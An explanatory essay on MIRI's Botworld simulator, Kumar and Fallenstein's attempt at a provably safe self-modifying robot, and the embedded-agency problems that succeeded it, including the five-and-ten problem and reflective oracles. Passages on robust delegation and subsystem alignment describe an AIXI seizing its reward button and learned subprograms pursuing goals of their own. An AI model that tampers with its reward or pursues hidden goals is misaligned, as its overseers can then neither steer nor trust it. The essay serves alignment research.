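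The name comes from the proof, which may use a different model of the logic for each value of t. The system still can't justify itself on its own, because someone outside it has to accept L(t) for every t. That assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists sometimes use.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They needed two copies of the logic, an outer one in which they proved theorems and an inner one that those theorems were about. Kumar and others had already shown that anything provable in the inner logic is true in all its models. The new software built a model in which statements of the inner logic meant the same as their outer counterparts, so proving an inner statement also established its outer counterpart. The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines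 of proof script.

The implementation also turned up problems that nobody had noticed on paper. HOL is polymorphic, meaning that a single definition can apply to many types of object, such as lists of numbers and lists of truth values. The software tagged each object with its type to keep these uses apart inside the model. Fallenstein had expected some surprises, and in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) expressed a worry that researchers who worked only on the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The next goal was to build toy agents that used the method.

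### How far the robot got

For the robot itself, Kumar and Fallenstein wrote Botworld.HOL, a formal definition of Botworld in which a computer can check proofs about what robots will do. They replaced constree with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has itself been the subject of a machine-checked proof. By January 2017 the project stood like this:

| Part | What it was for | State |
|---|---|---|
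| CakeML | Running the robots' policies | Working |
| Translators from HOL | Turning definitions into CakeML programs and into Candle's logic | Working |
| Candle | Proving theorems inside the robot | In progress |
| Model polymorphism library | Letting the robot trust its successors | In progress |
| Botworld.HOL | Defining the world and the effects of actions | Written |
| Suggester-verifier | Choosing the robot's actions and successors | Designed |
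| Proof that the design is correct | Showing that the robot is safe | Partial |

One obstacle was that the verifier has to run the suggester, a program it receives as data, and CakeML had no verified way to do this. Kumar and Fallenstein instead inserted the suggester's code into the larger program beforehand. A command for running new code at runtime would have been neater, but defining such a command precisely and implementing it verifiably was still a research problem.

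The size of the proofs was a bigger problem. To prove anything about its actions, the suggester needs definitions of Botworld, the utility function and all the machinery for model polymorphism inside the inner logic. The 2015 software handled small examples, but its running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun work on a replacement that took as many definitions as possible as axioms, and on tools for moving statements between the levels.

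Kumar thought the robot was possible but would take more effort than they had expected. He estimated that it needed four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the prerequisites. Most of that earlier work had produced general tools such as CakeML, so it should not be counted as effort spent on a Botworld robot. Even counting only the four remaining person-years, the grant came to about $9,200 for each.

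The original proposal was to build the agent, but by the 2017 talks the project had become an attempt to find out how far theorem-proving technology was from being able to build it. The project did answer that question. The CakeML project has since released Candle, a verified version of the existing theorem prover HOL Light, but nobody seems to have gone back and finished the agent.

### Why nobody carried on

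Soares, Fallenstein and Kumar do not appear to have published a retrospective on Botworld. A reader later asked under the original announcement whether there had been any follow-ups, and apparently got no answer. The reasons the work stopped have to be inferred from what people wrote while it was under way.

MIRI's modest aim of using Botworld as an explanatory tool is well documented, and it accounts for the lack of contests and further releases. After the Precommitment game, Soares may have had little more to explain with it. But Kumar and Fallenstein wanted much more than an illustration, so MIRI's modest aim can't be why their project stopped.

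Constree was another known difficulty. The original report warned that many robots would need to reason about Botworld's laws, and that encoding those laws in constree was "no trivial task". It suggested using an easier language where necessary, and Kumar and Fallenstein did so. Constree may well have put off volunteers, but it could be replaced.

The lack of an agent to put in the robot was a more serious problem. AIXItl was far too slow, and the decision theories that interested MIRI existed only as ideas about how an agent should choose. A simpler world would not have helped much. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a later proposal for a new test world, calls Botworld useful but "pretty complex" and favours something closer to Core War. The proposed instructions are simple, but the proposal's sketch of an agent for one of the test dilemmas does not explain the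 parts that nobody knew how to write in 2014. The agent "somehow" analyses another program and "somehow" infers that this program controls the money.

Kumar and Fallenstein got further because they avoided this problem. Their verifier worked with any suggester, even a stupid one, and the interesting part was the proof. Their work is also the best evidence against the comment that a case simple enough to program is simple enough to solve by hand, because they learned things from implementing model polymorphism even though the theory was already on paper. Their obstacle was instead the amount of work the proofs took, which is the only reason for stopping that has a figure attached.

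MIRI may also have lost interest, though nobody there seems to have said that Botworld ended for this reason. In Obergurgl, Kumar described the problem as part of MIRI's 2014 agenda and noted that MIRI had other agendas. He and Fallenstein also wanted new designs that could use logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. This suggests that agents which act only on proofs had begun to look too narrow, and MIRI's later embedded agency programme covered much wider ground. But outsiders would see much the same thing if a small grant had run out.

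Proof may be a smaller obstacle today. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin of Harvard argued that progress in verification and language models is a reason to revisit self-modifying systems, provided that each modification carries a proof. Kumar and Fallenstein's verifier had essentially the same requirement. Much of their remaining work was laborious proof engineering, so the robot might well take fewer than four person-years now. But their list of what was still missing began with specifications, exact statements of what a safe AI system has to do, and these have to be written before proving can start.

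## Did embedded agency replace Botworld?

Embedded agency took over most of Botworld's questions, but nobody replaced the simulator. The name "embedded agency" comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two MIRI researchers who published a series of illustrated posts in 2018, including *Decision Theory* (31 October 2018). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presented the same material as a survey of open problems. Kumar and Fallenstein had already reported in 2017 how far their robot was from working, so the new programme did not displace Botworld.

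The survey contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and is roughly in AIXI's position, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. MIRI had hoped Botworld would help explain such difficulties to outsiders. The survey does this with a few drawings of Alexei and Emmy, so it is fair to say that it replaced Botworld in this role.

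None of the 63 references in *Embedded Agency* is to Botworld, but the two are closely linked. Demski and Garrabrant describe their problems as largely a "refactoring" of MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein wrote. Soares also published a paper on realistic world-models in 2015, which Wyeth treats in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) as a shorter, slightly more formal statement of the same criticism of AIXI. That paper includes a new version of the HeatingUp game that replaces Omega with a box of prizes.

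### Four problems on a grid

Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, and warned that these four topics overlap. Botworld can illustrate part of each topic.

Decision theory usually takes a function from actions to rewards and picks the action that scores highest. Emmy has no such function, because her action is itself part of the world and only one action will ever happen. Botworld can pose the resulting puzzles well, since two robots can run the same program and a robot like Omega can read another's code before trading. But a run of the game shows only what followed from the action the robot took. A person outside the game can load a different robot and start again, which the robot itself cannot do.

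Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than its world. Botworld limits every robot's memory and ticks and tells it only about its own square. A robot might know all the rules and still be unable to work out what happens next. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot describe it, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. They also discuss "ontological crises", in which an agent finds that something it values does not appear in its better model of the world. Few such crises could arise in Botworld, because robot parts are already the smallest things in it.

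Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds, or becomes, a more capable successor. Botworld's Build command makes it routine for robots to create successors, and Kumar and Fallenstein attempted a hard case with their robot. But the obstacle they met, which comes from Löb's theorem, is in the robot's logic and would not be visible on the grid.

Botworld also avoids the problem of giving the successor the right goal. Somebody outside the world calculates the score by an exact rule, and no robot can tamper with it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. A clever enough AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. A designer could put such a button on Botworld's grid and program a robot to care about it, but pressing it would not count toward the player's score.

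Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside a single agent. If an agent searches a large space of programs for one that solves its problem, it may find a program that pursues a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who want other things. A robot's registers can hold such a program, and a Botworld game might reveal it misbehaving, but no number of successful games could establish that the program was safe.

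Demski and Garrabrant give a mathematical reason. Suppose a program should print 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of length n print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. An observer who only watches the output must wait out the longest such delay to be certain that a program will never print a 0, and that delay grows with n faster than any computable function.

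### Proving one's way to $5

The survey's best-known example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world. Let A be the note it takes and U the amount it gets. The rules are that U = 5 if A = 5, and U = 10 if A = 10.

The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

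This looks safe. The obvious proof has x = 5 and y = 10, which gives the agent no reason to take the $5. But consider the following statement, P:

*If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.*

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A = 10 is false. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true whatever comes after "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
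4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can go through this reasoning itself, and therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves P.
6. P therefore has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Once the agent takes the $5, A = 10 is false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both true, and the system remains consistent. The agent acts on the first statement, which is useless for making the decision.

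A forum post, *Issue with the 5-10 problem*, objects that the argument conflates the claim that P has a proof with the claim that the agent's search will find it. These claims do differ, because a proof may exist but be too long for the agent to reach. The argument therefore needs both a long enough search and a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. Demski and Garrabrant state only that the search must be long enough.

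That condition is also why a simulation would be misleading. If somebody loaded this agent into a Botworld robot and put the two notes in front of it, the robot would probably run out of time on any realistic processor and take the $10, because the time needed to search blindly through proofs grows exponentially with their length. The design would appear to work, but a robot with a far better processor would take the $5, and the only way to know this beforehand is to work through the logic.

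Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making $10 the default, so that a proof could only lead the agent to take the $5. An agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds would take the $10, because the correct proof is short. But making the world harder to predict, without changing what it does, lengthens the correct proof and barely lengthens the misleading one.

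Probabilities do not remove the difficulty either. An agent certain that it will not take the $10 gives that action probability zero, so the expected payoff from taking it becomes 0/0. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take unexpected actions to learn what they lead to, but this fails when others can read its code. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. An occasional random theft might pay, because the interviewer cannot predict it, but nobody would hire a guard with a policy of stealing. The random theft would therefore teach the guard the wrong lesson, that stealing pays. This case would make a good Botworld game, with a robot like Omega as the interviewer.

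Anyone who states a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a hole for it, and Demski and Garrabrant consider this division "most of the work". Kumar and Fallenstein made it by hand with their "state with a hole". Demski and Garrabrant wanted to know how an agent could make it from inside the world, and they said the answers to such puzzles "don't need to run".

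### Looking for a simpler world

Some people still wanted something that would run. On 23 August 2019, a user of the forum LessWrong called lemonhope posted *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, which proposed a new automaton for dilemmas from all four areas. The post compares Botworld with two older worlds:

| | Game of Life | Core War | Botworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What an agent is** | A pattern of cells | A program in shared memory | A robot with its own registers |
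| **Can others damage part of its program?** | Yes | Yes | No, only all of it |
| **Goal** | None | Outlast the other programs | Whatever the game's designer values |
| **Verdict in the post** | Too verbose for writing dilemmas by hand | Close to what is needed | Useful but complex |

The hardest part of the plan was Omega, which had to predict the agent reliably by running a copy of it, without getting stuck in a loop or letting the copy escape. lemonhope had "no idea" how to do this, and the post suggests that Omega might have to sit outside the universe. Botworld's Omega avoids the problem by checking a template instead of running a copy.

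The post also lists ways the project might fail. The designer might have to mark where the agent starts, which would give away the boundary the agent is supposed to work out. Automated search might be the only way to find successful agents, and those agents might be incomprehensible. Nobody seems to have built the automaton.

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, presents a small test suite with three environments in code and three more on paper. In these worlds, events can change an agent's sensors, available actions or learning algorithm. In one, an agent that steps on a square of whisky acts mostly at random from then on. Miles's algorithm sends a copy of itself onto the square first, watches how much reward the copy collects, and follows only if the copy does better. This usually worked, but in one run the copy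 did better by chance and the agent followed it onto the whisky.

Miles's design keeps more of the Cartesian boundary than Botworld does. Its rewards come from outside the world, and an agent cannot build another agent from parts. He thought Core War was more fully embedded but gave agents little to learn because it has only one goal.

Core War is the one researchers still use. In January 2026, *Import AI 440* (Clark, 2026) described Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, in which a language model writes Core War programs and repeatedly modifies them to beat all the previous champions. A program written in a single attempt defeats only 1.7% of human-designed ones, but over many rounds the programs become more robust against human designs they have not faced. This is the automated search that lemonhope expected, and it works because survival is easy to score. It selects for programs that win fights,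 and a program can win without reasoning about itself.

In *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research @ IC Workshop*, Pepper also called for a safe, game-like sandbox for embedded agents. He was especially interested in games that an agent wins by revealing its internal state to an opponent. The Precommitment game is one of these, so part of what he wanted already existed.

### Agents that predict themselves

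The theorists took a different approach, which no simulator could run. Two agents that predict each other by running each other's code will never finish. AIXI models only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable, so it cannot model a world containing another AIXI. In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An ordinary oracle cannot answer such questions about machines that use the oracle, but a reflective oracle can, because it answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. For example, a machine might ask the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be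 wrong, but if the oracle says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Agency* counts this as progress, but notes that these agents still need unlimited computing power. Botworld robots have limited computing power, so none of them could be such an agent.

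*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, November 2025) uses reflective oracles to develop a fuller theory. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it. Joint AIXI does much the same, but the oracle allows the true universe to be among an agent's hypotheses. If it is, the agent's predictions converge on the truth.

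An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In Botworld's Prisoner's Dilemma, let c be the probability that the other robot cooperates if yours does, and d the probability that it cooperates if yours defects. Cooperating earns an average of 2c dollars and defecting earns 1 + 2d dollars, so cooperating is better when c − d is more than one half. Under classical game theory's assumption that the two choices are independent, c equals d and defecting is always better. For exact copies, c is 1 and d is 0, so cooperating earns $2 and defecting earns $1.

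The agents can infer that others resemble them without being told, because they give more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues proved that groups of such agents settle into approximate equilibria in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to everyone else's.

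Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that an agent never takes. Wyeth, who studied a similar agent, gives the example of an agent that swims well and wants to reach another island, but is not sure it will swim once in the water. It stays on the shore and never finds out. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later found a gap in the proof and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated. His agent avoids dividing by zero because it never gives a finite history zero probability. But it is not yet known what happens when an action's probability gets very close to zero, so the five-and-ten problem is not entirely solved.

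None of this needs a world like Botworld, because the results are theorems and nobody can run the ideal agents. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that current AI agents built on large predictive models are a practical counterpart to the ideal agents, because those models also predict actions and percepts. Researchers could test the idea by having two copies of one model play each other in an ordinary game. Botworld was built to let agents read each other's code, but the copies would not need to do that.
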